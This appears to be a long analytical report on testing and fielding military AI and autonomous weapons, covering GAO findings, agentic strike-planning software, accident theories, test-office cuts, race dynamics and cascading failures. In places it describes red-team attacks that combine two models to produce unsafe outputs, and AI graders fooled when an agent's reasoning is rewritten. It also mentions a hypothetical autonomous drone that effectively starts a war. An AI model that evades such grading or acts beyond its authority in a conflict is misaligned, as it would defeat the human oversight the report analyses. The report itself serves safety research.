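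Pentagon testers often lack the models they need. A December 2025 GAO review compared the Pentagon's test policies with the practices of leading companies, which involve testers early, test in repeated cycles and keep asking users for feedback. The companies also use digital twins, which are virtual copies of a specific system, and digital threads, which link the data about a system from design to use. The Pentagon's policies included some of these practices for software and urgent purchases, but largely omitted them for the two purchasing routes that account for most weapons spending.

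GAO also examined eight weapons programmes and found that none of their purchasing strategies or test plans considered using digital twins and threads to test in repeated cycles. Officials in nearly half the programmes had not consulted testers when writing the purchasing strategy. If testers are left out at that stage, the contract may not give them access to the contractor's data. Air Force officials told GAO that getting data and models had sometimes taken an extra year of negotiations.

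GAO was mainly concerned that weapons arrive too slowly, but its findings also matter for accidents, because government testers who don't have the contractor's model can't run their own simulated missions on it or check its accuracy. The Pentagon agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one. In November 2025 the Secretary of Defense ordered the department to modernise its test infrastructure and reduce test oversight. GAO had finished its draft by then and did not assess how the order would affect the problems it had found.

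### Searching for failures, proving limits and fielding in stages

Random trials mostly test easy cases. Testers can instead look for failures deliberately, for example by feeding the software thousands of slightly corrupted inputs or by breaking a component to see how the rest of the system reacts. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which an attacker who combined two AI models got unsafe outputs 43% of the time, compared with less than 3% for either model alone. Testing each model separately would have missed most of the danger.

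A deliberate search can find faults that 30,000 ordinary missions would miss, but it can't measure how often those faults will occur in use, because the testers chose the cases for their difficulty. If a search finds nothing, the weapon may be sound, or the testers may not have thought of the right cases.

Formal verification proves mathematically that a program obeys a stated rule for every possible input, which no number of trials can do. Engineers might prove, for instance, that a drone's software never permits an attack while its calculated position is outside an approved area. But the proof wouldn't help if jamming made the calculated position wrong, and it wouldn't show that a lorry inside the area was military. Richard and colleagues recommend proofs for outer limits like this because a mission goal written in ordinary language is too vague to verify formally. In one design they describe,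 engineers verify a policy before deployment and software then checks each action the AI proposes against it.

Staged fielding means using a weapon on a few missions, reviewing the results and then using it on more. If a fault causes an accident in 0.5% of missions, an army that flies 10,000 missions before reviewing the results can expect 50 accidents. If it instead flies 100 missions and then another 1,000, stopping at the first accident, it has a 39% chance of finding the fault in the first stage and is almost certain to find it by the end of the second. This assumes that it flies the missions one at a time and notices the accident. Staged fielding provides evidence from real use, but the army learns of the fault through a real accident. The early missions may also be easier than later ones, since commanders will sensibly start somewhere quiet.

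Monitoring a system after it is fielded can detect changes that no earlier test could have included. Richard and colleagues describe keeping an unchanged copy of the approved system, feeding it a sample of live inputs and checking whether the fielded version still behaves the same way. This comparison can show whether the fielded system has changed, but not whether the approved version was right. To find errors, someone has to find out what the weapon hit. If a drone destroys a farmer's lorry and nobody inspects the wreck, the attack may be recorded as a success.

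### Testing AI agents that plan a strike

In February 2026 the American company Scout AI (2026) published a video of its Fury software directing a ground vehicle and several drones in central California. A commander described the objective in ordinary language. Fury wrote a plan, got the commander's approval, gave each vehicle its tasks and adjusted the plan as the situation changed. According to Jacobs, in *AI agents push battlefield autonomy closer to reality in military tests*, a drone destroyed the target, an unarmed truck, with an explosive charge. An AI model with more than 100 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) planned the mission and delegated parts of it to smaller models on the vehicles.

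Jacobs writes that the strike happened "without real-time human intervention", while Scout AI says it kept a human operator in the loop for supervision. Both can be true if the operator watched and never stepped in. In that case, the system would have carried out the strike autonomously under human supervision, after a person had approved the original plan.

The video shows that the system can work, but it provides almost no evidence of how often the system fails. With one clean trial, the exact formula gives an upper bound of 95% on the failure rate. Scout AI may have run many more trials than it has published. It estimated that the system needed at least another year of development before it would be ready to deploy.

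Fury is an example of agentic AI, which is software built from AI agents. Richard and colleagues studied how militaries could test such systems for use in command and control, the work of directing forces. They reviewed 26 documents, mostly from American, British and NATO bodies, and extracted 240 testing practices. They then worked out which assumptions about the system under test each practice relies on. They also interviewed a dozen experts, whom they found through personal connections. They identified eight assumptions, all of which hold less well for AI agents.

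| Standard testing assumes that | Why AI agents weaken the assumption |
|---|---|
| Testers can sort possible behaviour into classes and sample each | Agents make up new actions as they work |
| Testers can specify the inputs in advance | Agents choose which sources to consult |
| The connected tools and platforms stay the same | The set can grow after approval |
| Repeated trials are independent draws from a stable process | A small early difference changes every later step |
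| Results stay valid until someone declares a change | Stored memories change behaviour without a new software version |
| The objective stays fixed | Agents reorder priorities as the situation changes |
| Tests of the parts are a reliable guide to the whole | One agent's output becomes another's input |
| A person can understand the system and intervene in time | Behaviour keeps changing, and delegation leaves less time |

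They illustrate the first assumption with an invented system that recommends where to send military units. One recommendation moves a maintenance unit between support areas. Another takes away the unit protecting the main attack an hour before the attack begins. Both look like ordinary reassignments to a tester, so he might try one and assume the other is safe.

Fury seems to weaken several of the assumptions. It reads each vehicle's documentation and writes instructions for that vehicle, so adding a new type of drone changes the system that testers approved. It also assigns tasks in ordinary language, so testers would need to check whether rewording an order changes the attack. And since Fury adjusts the plan during the mission, the plan it is carrying out may no longer be the one the commander approved.

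Richard and colleagues propose replacing the broad claim that a system is safe with narrower claims that testers can support. Officials would approve an agent for a stated role under stated conditions. Testers would examine every step the agent took, because it can reach an acceptable result by a dangerous route. They would also run the same task repeatedly to measure how much its behaviour varies. Software would check high-consequence actions against fixed rules before the agent could carry them out. Test results would expire under defined conditions, and a named authority would be responsible for the remaining uncertainty.

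Checking every step takes a lot of work, so testers may want another AI model to do the grading. In one study the paper cites, researchers rewrote an agent's reasoning but left its actions unchanged, and the grader's false-positive rate rose by up to 90%. Richard and colleagues therefore think AI graders are better for deciding what people should examine than for certifying a system.

Their case is strongest on memory and added tools, where the system in use plainly differs from the one that was tested. They inferred the weaknesses from documents and did not test any agents, so it is unknown how much these matter in practice. Classified programmes may already have solutions. The paper also does not cover how to test human supervision, which governments rely on heavily when they promise that such systems will be safe.

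### Compared with existing weapons and crews

A weapons maker could fairly object that nobody tests any weapon to this standard. No army will fire 30,000 expensive missiles to test one model, and no air-defence crew has to complete 30,000 realistic drills without a mistake. Existing weapons make mistakes too, as the Patriot did in 2003, so if armies demanded this only of AI, they might keep using something worse.

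This is a good reason to compare a new weapon with whatever it would replace. If human crews attack the wrong target in 1 engagement in 100, about 300 clean trials are enough to show that a machine does better. But militaries often have no baseline for human error, as with Maven.

Testers could compare crews with a machine by giving both the same difficult scenes, such as airliners flying close to simulated attackers. Suppose that in 200 scenes the crews fire at ten airliners and the machine at two. If they were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large in only about 4% of such tests. This comparison takes far fewer trials than measuring a rare failure on ordinary missions because difficult scenes produce more mistakes. It wouldn't give the accident rate in war, but it would be good evidence about which handles these scenes better.

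A machine could make fewer mistakes per mission than a human crew and still cause more accidents. If it makes half as many mistakes per mission but an army uses it ten times as often, there will be five times as many accidents. Many copies may also make the same mistake at once because they run the same software. A hundred drones might all attack the same kind of bus on the same morning, which a hundred separate crews are unlikely to do. Testers should therefore estimate how many copies could fail at once, as well as the average error rate.

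## Complexity, procurement and the pressure to field early

A test helps only if somebody acts on the result. According to *Machine Failing*, operational testing before 2003 had shown that the Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but nobody corrected the fault or taught crews about it. A Patriot crew then shot down the British Tornado after the computer made this mistake. Researchers disagree about whether the main cause of such accidents is the machine's complexity, the organisation that runs it, or the way the military bought it.

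### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed normal accident theory after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. He argued that some systems will eventually have an accident that nobody could have foreseen. These systems are complex, so small faults can combine in unexpected ways, and tightly coupled, so steps follow one another too fast to leave much time to intervene. He called such accidents "normal" because they are inherent in the system, not because they happen often.

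Perrow thought no organisation could fully solve the problem of controlling systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Tight coupling requires central control because a small mishap spreads quickly, but the complexity means that people on the spot who understand the machine need to make the decisions. Extra safety devices may not help either, since each one adds parts that can interact with the rest.

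Scott Sagan applied the theory to nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety*. One of his examples is an American bomber that crashed near Thule, Greenland, in January 1968 with four hydrogen bombs aboard. It was monitoring the early-warning radar at Thule so that commanders could find out what had happened if they lost contact with the base. This precaution against false alarms could have caused one, because if one of the bombs had produced a nuclear explosion and destroyed the radar, it would have looked like the start of a Soviet attack.

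Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, agree that complexity makes design errors harder to find but reject Perrow's theory that accidents are inevitable in whole industries. Perrow put aircraft and nuclear weapons among the most complex and tightly coupled systems, yet airliners rarely crash and no nuclear weapon has ever produced a nuclear explosion by accident. He ranked mining much lower, though it has always been dangerous. Perrow admitted in a footnote that he might have judged an industry's complexity and coupling partly from how often it had accidents, which would make the theory circular.

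The absence of an accidental nuclear explosion in about 80 years is weaker evidence against Perrow's normal accident theory than it looks, because it rules out, at 95% confidence, only a constant risk above roughly 4% a year (3 ÷ 80). Leveson and colleagues point out that people can read Sagan's near misses as proof of luck or as proof of good defences. The theory fits both readings, which makes it hard to test.

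The most useful objection from Perrow's critics is that designers can choose how tightly to couple a system. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft far apart, so they have time to correct a mistake before two planes collide. Perrow's two properties, complexity and tight coupling, are therefore more useful for comparing designs than for predicting which industries will have disasters.

### Crews that rarely have accidents

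In 1984, three researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began to study organisations that do dangerous work with few accidents, including two American aircraft carriers. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) considered flight operations at sea the most extreme activity they had studied. They wrote that Perrow's view seemed well grounded in both theory and experience, which made the carriers' safety record a puzzle.

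High-reliability theory grew out of this work. It holds that an organisation can keep failures very rare if its members constantly look for small problems, distrust simple explanations and let the person who knows most make the decision, whatever their rank. The Berkeley team had expected a warship's crew to follow set procedures and were surprised by how adaptable the crew was. Flying from the ship is so complex that no one on or off it can know every task needed for a safe flight, so each person has to understand part of the work and speak up when something looks wrong.

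The US Navy lost 776 aircraft in 1954 and seven in 2015, according to Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind*. The crews' habits can't explain all of this improvement, because the fleet also shrank and both aircraft and flight decks got better. Leveson and colleagues add that the carrier studies took place in peacetime, when a crew could delay or divert aircraft if something went wrong. *Organizing for Reliability* notes that the researchers studied parts of larger organisations, which may not represent the whole. A carrier can have excellent flight crews and still have a missile crew that misunderstands an order, as happened on the Saratoga in 1992.

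American submarines also have an extremely low accident rate. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) attributes this to rigorous procedures, such as the Navy's SUBSAFE programme. This explanation only partly fits the theory, because the theory's supporters also praise experienced crews who know when to bypass a rule.

Good habits can also lapse quickly. In 2001 the submarine USS Greeneville hit a Japanese fishing vessel. APSF (2003), an American patient-safety newsletter, blames the collision partly on a sonar operator and a technician who didn't question their captain, though their jobs required it. It says the crew went from high to low reliability within hours. If a crew counts as highly reliable until the day it has an accident, this theory is as circular as Perrow's.

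### Software written without its users

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *Machine Failing* that both theories start too late in a system's life, because designers have already made most of the decisions that affect safety by the time a crew receives it. He cites a study of military aviation mishaps that estimated that 70 to 90% of such decisions are made at the concept stage.

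American military software has typically followed the waterfall model. Officials write the requirements, a contractor designs and codes the software, and users try it only after it is built. Ding sees three ways this leads to accidents. Contractors build confusing displays because they don't know how people work under stress. They miss conditions that a user would have mentioned, such as the long running times that caused the Patriot's failure at Dhahran. And by the time users report a fault, it may cost too much to correct.

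Two of Ding's four cases are the Vincennes and the Patriot shootdowns of 2003. The Vincennes crew shot down an airliner that they thought was descending when it was climbing. In the mid-1970s Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, the company that developed the ship's Aegis system, had argued for a display that showed how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing. Jaffe, who had served in Vietnam on ships with similar systems, recalls screaming at his boss about this, but Aegis went to sea without the display. He also says the Navy reviewed the written requirements in one meeting that lasted a few hours. By Ding's count, the 153-page official report on the Vincennes shootdown refers to the captain more than 70 times and never to RCA.

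Ding finds the same pattern in the Patriot, which Raytheon developed with little feedback from users until the work was nearly complete. John Hawley, the Army psychologist who studied its crews, recalls an early control panel so sensitive that an insect could change the settings by landing on it. The Army had already spent the money, so it fielded the panel anyway.

### The USS McCain collision

On August 21, 2017, the American destroyer USS John S. McCain turned suddenly to port near the Strait of Malacca and hit an oil tanker. Ten sailors died. The ship's steering depended on software, and the accident is the clearest of Ding's cases.

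About an hour earlier, the captain had switched the navigation system to a backup mode. In this mode, sailors at different stations could take over the steering, and separate stations could control each propeller. As the crew moved some controls between stations, the steering went to a station where nobody expected it, and they thought the steering had failed. When they tried to slow the ship, only one propeller slowed, which sharpened the turn. The crew used touch screens, which don't let a sailor feel the position of a control as a mechanical throttle does.

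Each theory explains part of the accident. As Perrow would have expected, splitting control of the propellers between stations added complexity that the ship didn't need, and a crowded strait left little time to recover. The sailors on the bridge were exhausted and poorly trained on the system, which a highly reliable organisation would not have allowed. But the captain's use of the backup mode counts against high-reliability theory, because it removed safeguards and was the sort of workaround the theory tends to praise. He had got used to the mode partly because he couldn't understand some of the automated functions during sea trials.

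Ding traces the accident to 2008, when the Navy announced a contract with Northrop Grumman for the system. The Navy didn't consult its own experts on how people use machines. Sailors later told investigators that they regularly disabled the touch screens to avoid accidentally moving the rudder, and that they ignored fault warnings because the displays were hard to read. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, concluded that the design had made the crew's errors more likely.

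The Navy dismissed the ship's top officers, but Ding found that nobody responsible for the software faced consequences. In 2019 the Navy announced simpler touch screens and physical throttles. Ding sees no evidence that users would help with the redesign. That criticism seems a little harsh, since the Navy had surveyed its crews after the collision and they had overwhelmingly asked for mechanical controls.

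The software made the mistake easy to make, but it wasn't the only reason nobody corrected it in time. A rested crew that knew the system might have realised that another station had the steering.

### The Kabul airlift and the limits of four cases

Ding's fourth case went well. In August 2021, the United States and its allies flew more than 120,000 people out of Kabul in 17 days as the Taliban took over Afghanistan. The US Air Force scheduled arrivals and departures with software from its software unit, Kessel Run, which builds programs in short cycles and has users try each version.

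The airlift involved 2,627 flights, or about 155 a day, which was more than the software could handle, and it began to have trouble loading. Within 12 hours, the Kessel Run team had made several corrections. They tested the changes on a separate copy of the software first, while liaison officers asked the people planning the flights what they needed. The programme that Kessel Run replaced had gone to Lockheed Martin in 2006 and still had little contact with users a decade later.

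The airlift is good evidence that such a team can repair software quickly, but not that the software fails less often, since it did fail. Ding acknowledges that the case covers only one mission and that the stakes were lower. A mistake might have sent up a plane without a tanker to refuel it, forcing it to land somewhere that might not accept its passengers.

Four chosen cases can't show how much the waterfall model raises the accident rate. If 90% of military systems came from waterfall projects and the method made no difference to safety, there would still be about a 73% chance (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) that three accidents picked at random would all involve such systems. A fair comparison would also include waterfall systems that caused no accidents and iterative ones that did.

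Ding deliberately chose accidents that other scholars had used to illustrate the two older theories, so he didn't pick the easiest cases for his own theory. He also grants that each accident had several overlapping causes. All four cases are American, because he needed interviews and archives. He makes a strong case that poor design contributed to these accidents, but a much weaker one that buying software differently would have prevented most of them.

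### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objects to looking for a faulty part after an accident. In *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* (2019), she describes a US Navy pilot who had orders to aim at the aircraft ahead and fire a dummy missile as a test. The software could substitute another missile if the chosen one was badly placed. An antenna stood between the dummy and the target, so the software fired a live missile. The pilot had followed his instructions, and every component had done what its designers intended.

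Leveson treats safety as a matter of control. A pilot, crew or computer controls something based on a picture of its current state, and accidents often happen when that picture is wrong and no feedback corrects it. Commanders likewise control crews through training and orders, and officials control contractors through requirements and reviews, so each level needs accurate reports from the one below. Leveson finds that in major, well-investigated losses, such as that of the space shuttle Columbia, management and organisation mattered at least as much as technical faults.

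Testers knew that the Patriot could mistake aircraft for missiles, but the officials who could have paid for a correction didn't make sure it was made, a failure that a better radar would not have prevented.

Engineers have used Leveson's method to look for ways that the American missile-defence system could launch by mistake. She illustrates the results with a fictional version of the system, in which a computer tells a launcher to get ready when it detects a threat and cancels the order if the target turns out to be friendly. The two messages travel on different channels, so if the order is delayed, the cancellation can arrive first and the launcher stays ready to fire. Separate tests of the computer and the launcher would probably miss this.

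The method is better at finding hazards than at explaining accidents. An investigator who considers everyone from the operator to Congress will always find some failure of management, and the theory provides no way to tell which failure mattered most.

Leveson and Ding also disagree about the remedy. Ding favours agile development, in which programmers release early versions and revise them with users. Leveson says it is "patently false" that engineers must build safety-critical software before they can know what it should do. She holds up the space shuttle's flight software, which had very few errors, as a model. NASA kept direct control of it and set out detailed requirements before anyone wrote code.

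The disagreement is narrower than it sounds. Ding concedes that continuous releases may not suit nuclear command systems, and careful requirements help little if nobody has asked the crew what they need. A contractor could try rough displays with sailors for months, then settle the requirements and test the final version rigorously. But this takes time, which weapons programmes often lack.

### Rivalry and shortened tests

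Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy, argues in CNAS's *Technology Roulette* (2018) that the pursuit of military superiority makes accidents more likely. New technology soon spreads to other countries, which may have lower safety standards and less funding for them. As the number of systems grows, they can interact in ways nobody planned. Superiority may deter attacks but not accidents. Danzig also expects keeping humans in the loop to help little, and less over time.

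Scharre argues more specifically that rivalry shortens testing. He doesn't think there is an AI arms race in the usual sense, because AI research made up only about 0.7% of the Pentagon's budget in 2020. His argument about testing doesn't depend on that figure, which is now old, because a military that merely believes it is in a race may field a system before finishing the tests, and its rivals may then do the same.

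The V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that tilts its rotors to take off like a helicopter, is an example of rushed testing. Under pressure to keep to its schedule, the programme flew only 33 of 103 planned tests of vortex ring state, a dangerous airflow condition. That condition later caused a crash in April 2000 that killed 19 service members. The programme's manager said that meeting a funding deadline had taken priority over doing all the testing they could.

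The Osprey case shows that skipping tests can kill people, but the pressure to skip them came from a budget rather than a rival. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* lists other domestic causes of haste, including the US military's "can-do" culture and programme managers who exaggerate what a weapon will do to get money for it. Ending a rivalry would not remove the budget pressure or these other causes.

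Slow procurement doesn't prevent haste. The F-35 took 25 years from conception to first deployment, yet production began before the first test flight.

### A simple model of a race

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) used a mathematical model to show how competition could reduce safety. The model was about a race to build the first very powerful AI, but they think it also applies to other races where finishing first brings a large advantage.

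Each of *n* teams has a skill level, drawn at random between 0 and a number *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. A team's score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. When *μ* is large, skill matters more than risk-taking. The winner succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

In the model, each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If *e* is 1, a team considers losing to a rival as bad as a disaster. Each team makes the best choice it can, given what the others are doing.

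Suppose no team knows anyone's skill, including its own. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than letting a rival win, so it gains *ε* × *s* × *e*/*μ*. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it now runs an extra risk of *ε*, which costs it *ε*/*n*. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

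*s* × *e*/*μ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *μ*/(*e* × *n*)

If this is more than 1, the teams choose full safety. The chance of disaster is 1 − *s*. The table gives results for example values, including cases in which teams know more.

| Teams | Enmity (*e*) | Importance of skill (*μ*) | Disaster risk if teams know no one's skill | If each knows only its own | If all know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
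| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |

In these examples, the risk rises with more teams and more enmity, and falls when skill matters more. Surprisingly, the risk is lowest when teams don't know how they compare with their rivals. A leading team that knows a rival is close behind has a strong reason to cut corners, while one that knows it is far ahead can be more careful.

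This need not contradict Scharre's advice that states should be open about how they test AI, because the information in the model is about how capable each team is. A country could publish its test standards without revealing how good its weapons are.

Armstrong and colleagues didn't fit the model to any real race, so the percentages aren't forecasts. The model also describes most weapons poorly, because the first to finish doesn't win everything. An army that fields a drone a year after its rival still has a drone, so it has less reason to take risks to finish first. The model does show that if coming second is bad enough, teams can end up with little safety even when none of them is reckless.

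### Evidence from Russia, Ukraine and China

It is hard to tell whether rivalry has shortened tests outside the United States. Scharre quotes a 2021 report in which an American commission on AI predicted that Russia and China would test military AI less rigorously than the United States, but this was a rival's prediction rather than a finding. He also notes that Soviet and Russian submarines have had many more accidents than American ones, which suggests weaker safety habits but is not evidence about AI.

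Russia's use of autonomous drones over Zaporizhzhia in 2026 is better evidence of pressure to field weapons early, because Russia apparently tried out immature weapons on a city. Ukraine also fixes problems with its drones while using them in combat. But both countries are at war, so these cases mainly show that war shortens testing, since an army losing soldiers every day has a reason to hurry that a peacetime army lacks.

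Little is public about how China tests its military AI. American officials who cite Chinese speed as a reason to hurry may be right, but outsiders can't check how many tests China skips, if any. If Scharre is right, just believing that China skips tests could be enough to make the United States cut its own testing.

### Cuts to the Pentagon's test office

Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983. Members of both parties believed that the armed services were compromising tests and not telling them the full truth about new weapons, according to the Stimson Center's *Are We in a Pentagon Wars 2.0?*. The services still run most of the tests, but the office checks that their test plans are sound and that the data support the results, then reports to Congress.

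In May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office to cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30. The number had risen to 45 by September, according to a June 2026 GAO review reported by Military Times (2026). The planned cut in actual staff was less steep. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* (2025) reported a reduction from about 94 people to 46, including military personnel, but the office was also to lose most of its 100 to 200 contractors.

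The office's oversight list shrank from 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, after several years between 237 and 266. Some programmes left the list for ordinary reasons, such as completed tests or cancellation, and others because the office decided that oversight was no longer necessary. Even with the shorter list, the office had about 3.8 programmes for each authorised civilian post, up from 2.1.

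Staff told GAO that they had to take on more programmes, some in areas they didn't know well. They were short of expertise in electronic warfare, which includes the jamming that has defeated many drones in Ukraine. The end of one support contract also disrupted their access to test data for about two months.

The office oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on a fast route called the middle tier of acquisition. Staff worried that the services could use this route to avoid tests that the law otherwise requires. The office's legal mandate doesn't explicitly cover such programmes, so the cuts may not be the main reason for the low number. One question GAO raised for Congress is whether the mandate should cover them.

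GAO concluded that the cuts had raised the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented faults, but it did not identify any such weapon or any resulting accident. Some of its evidence came from staff who had just lost most of their colleagues and had an interest in more posts. Still, any accidents would probably not appear quickly, since a weapon that is not properly tested in 2026 may not see combat for years.

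Outsiders are now less likely to hear of such a fault, if one exists. On July 30, 2026, the Pentagon restricted access to 25 years of the office's unclassified annual reports. It said adversaries could use AI to combine scattered details into profiles of American weaknesses, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026). Greg Williams of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argues that a 2011 law requires the office to post these reports online. Two members of Congress wrote to Hegseth demanding an explanation by August 26, Military Times reported.

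The Pentagon's worry is reasonable, since a list of what doesn't work is useful to an enemy. But the reports had been public for years, so any serious rival could already have copies, and the watchdog group POGO (2026) has put an archive online. The restriction will do more to hide future reports than past ones. William LaPlante, a former head of Pentagon procurement, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the annual report worked because the press covered it and Congress then paid attention.

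### The cost of waiting

"We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," Hegseth said in November 2025. He argues that troops who wait for a perfect weapon have to fight with a worse one, or with none. He also called the test office's work partly redundant and said it slowed the delivery of weapons to troops. Some of the office's defenders partly agree, including Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, who said it added value but was burdensome, and that scaling it back might make some sense.

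An invented example shows when fielding a weapon early is justified. Suppose a new defence against drones would save four soldiers a month, and the remaining tests would take six months. In that time, 24 soldiers would die while the army waited. Suppose also that there is a 10% chance that the weapon has a hidden fault that would kill 60 people, and that the tests would certainly find it. On average, the tests would save six lives, fewer than the 24 lost by waiting, so the army should field the weapon now. It should wait only if the chance of such a fault is above 40% (24 ÷ 60).

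In peacetime the weapon saves nobody in those six months, so the same tests are worth doing even if a fault is unlikely. Having the weapon in the field may deter a war, which is the strongest argument against waiting, but this benefit is very hard to estimate, and people who want the weapon will tend to overestimate it.

The figure of four lives a month also has to be based on operational tests, because delaying a weapon leads to deaths only if the weapon works. Without tests, an army may rush out a defence that stops few drones, and its soldiers will take risks because they trust it.

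Faster testing would reduce the conflict between speed and safety. The Defense Science Board (2024) recommended that the Pentagon test continuously, from early research through training and operations, instead of tying tests to stages of procurement. The National Academies trace this idea to a 1998 proposal that aimed, among other things, to find design flaws earlier, when they cost much less to correct. An article in War on the Rocks argues that faster fielding requires faster test results.

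Continuous testing would also give users a say early on, as Ding wants. But it requires more tests over a longer period, and someone independent has to check them. Greg Zacharias, a former chief scientist of the test office, said that its staff taught the services how to design flight tests within budget. Cutting those staff saves money immediately but makes it harder to test quickly and thoroughly.

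## How one malfunction spreads or provokes a rival

Whether an army should field a weapon early depends partly on how much harm a hidden fault could do. A fault that wastes one missile costs the army some money, but the same fault could kill hundreds of people if nobody can stop the weapon in time or if every copy has it. It could also start a war if a rival mistakes the accident for an attack.

### Damage before anyone can stop it

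According to Scharre, the damage a system could do if it fails depends on how hazardous its task is and how long someone takes to correct the failure. For a weapon, the damage also depends on how fast it attacks, how much ammunition it carries and how far it can travel.

In 2016, Scharre compared several weapons that attack enemy radars, asking what would happen if each had the same fault and mistook friendly objects for enemy radars. A HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that a person has chosen, so it has little chance to find a wrong target. A Harpy can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours, and its operators may be unable to call it back. Each can hit only one target. A fully autonomous drone with several missiles, which was hypothetical at the time, could patrol for 8 to 24 hours and keep attacking the wrong targets until it ran out of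 missiles.

The arithmetic is simple. A launcher that attacks every 5 seconds and takes 30 seconds to stop makes 30 ÷ 5 = 6 wrong attacks. If 50 launchers have the same fault and meet the same conditions, they make 300. In general:

wrong attacks = launchers that fail × the smaller of (stopping time ÷ time between attacks) and (missiles in each launcher)

With four missiles each, the launchers would run out after 20 seconds, which would limit them to 200 wrong attacks. Nobody could press the stop button before the last missile had left.

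The figure of 300 also depends on one command stopping every launcher. If an operator had to stop them one after another, at 30 seconds each, the last would run for 25 minutes. With unlimited ammunition, the 50 launchers would make 7,650 wrong attacks.

Scharre argues that Patriot crews limited the damage in 2003 by quickly regaining control once they saw that something was wrong, and that a version nobody could stop might have shot down many more friendly aircraft. Patriots had repeatedly "fired" on friendly aircraft in training, so the loss of the Tornado was probably not a fluke. If he is right, operators can do less than governments usually promise. They may not prevent the first wrong attack, but they can stop a system before it makes many more.

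### The same fault in every copy

A common-mode failure is one fault that makes many copies of a system fail in the same way. The eight F-22s lost their computers this way at the international date line. Flying in a group gave them little protection because they all ran the same software.

Suppose each of the 50 launchers has a 1% chance of failing on any day, and each failure causes six wrong attacks. The average is three wrong attacks a day (50 × 1% × 6) whether the launchers fail separately or all together. Separate failures would cause wrong attacks on about 40% of days, usually six at a time, while failing together would cause 300 in one day, about once every 100 days.

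| | Launchers fail separately | All 50 fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Average wrong attacks per day | 3 | 3 |
| Chance of any wrong attack on a given day | 39% | 1% |
| Chance of more than 20 wrong attacks on a given day | 0.16% | 1% |
| Wrong attacks on a day when one launcher fails | Usually 6 | 300 |

The launchers with the shared fault have accidents on fewer days, so engineers get less warning. These launchers have about a 60% chance of going 50 days without an accident. Launchers that fail separately would almost certainly have had several accidents by then, and engineers would be looking for the cause. A rival might accept that six wrong attacks were an accident, but would find this much harder to believe about 300 attacks.

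Most weapons fall between failing all together and failing independently. American Patriot batteries shared a clock fault in 1991, but it made a battery lose its target only after many hours of running. Copies of a target-recognition program will likewise fail together only if they process similar scenes.

Scharre thinks differences among people protect an army against such mass failures. They usually do, but people can also make the same mistake. The reviewers who approved the school in Minab as a target apparently relied on the same outdated record.

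### When opposing machines react to each other

An accident can also spread if the enemy's automated systems react to it. The usual analogy is the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, when the Dow Jones index of American shares lost nearly 10% within minutes.

American regulators attributed the crash to a program that sold in 20 minutes what would normally take several hours to sell, and to high-speed trading programs that reacted and drove prices down. Others disputed this. In 2015, prosecutors charged a London trader with manipulating the market, and one official said his conduct had been significantly responsible for an imbalance that helped cause the crash. Scharre thinks several causes probably combined, though automated trading at least made the crash worse.

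Armies, like trading firms, hide their algorithms from rivals, so nobody can test how the programs will behave together. In both fields, the programs can react to each other faster than people can follow, and an opponent who learns how a program behaves can trick it.

Malfunctions are more dangerous in war than on the stock market because they are harder to stop or undo. Stock exchanges have circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices fall too fast, and on one day in August 2015 they did so more than 1,000 times. In war, Scharre notes, "there is no arbiter to call 'time out'". Exchanges also cancelled some of the most extreme trades from the 2010 flash crash, but nobody can cancel a missile strike after it happens. However, weapons have to be within range and they run out of ammunition, while a trading program can send thousands of orders a second.

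Whether a single shot leads to a spiral depends mainly on how strongly each side's system replies. Let *r* be the average number of shots a system fires for each enemy shot it detects. One accidental shot then leads to *r* replies, those lead to *r*² replies, and so on. If *r* is less than 1, the exchange dies out after an average total of:

1 + *r* + *r*² + ... = 1/(1 − *r*)

The total is 2 shots if *r* is 0.5 and 10 if it is 0.9. If *r* is 2, the number of shots doubles each round, and the tenth round of replies contains 1,024 shots. At five seconds a round, ten rounds take 50 seconds.

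Ship defences that shoot down incoming missiles don't attack the ship that fired the missiles, so their *r* is close to zero unless the enemy mistakes the interceptors for an attack. A system ordered to return fire could have a much higher *r*. The likelihood of a spiral therefore depends more on what the machines are allowed to shoot at than on automation alone. Cyber weapons that strike back automatically may come closest to the stock market, because they are fast and don't run out of ammunition.

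A weapon can also start a fight without malfunctioning. Scharre imagines a fully autonomous drone patrolling a tense area before a war. If it attacks a real enemy radar before anyone wanted an attack, it has identified its target correctly but has in effect decided to start the war.

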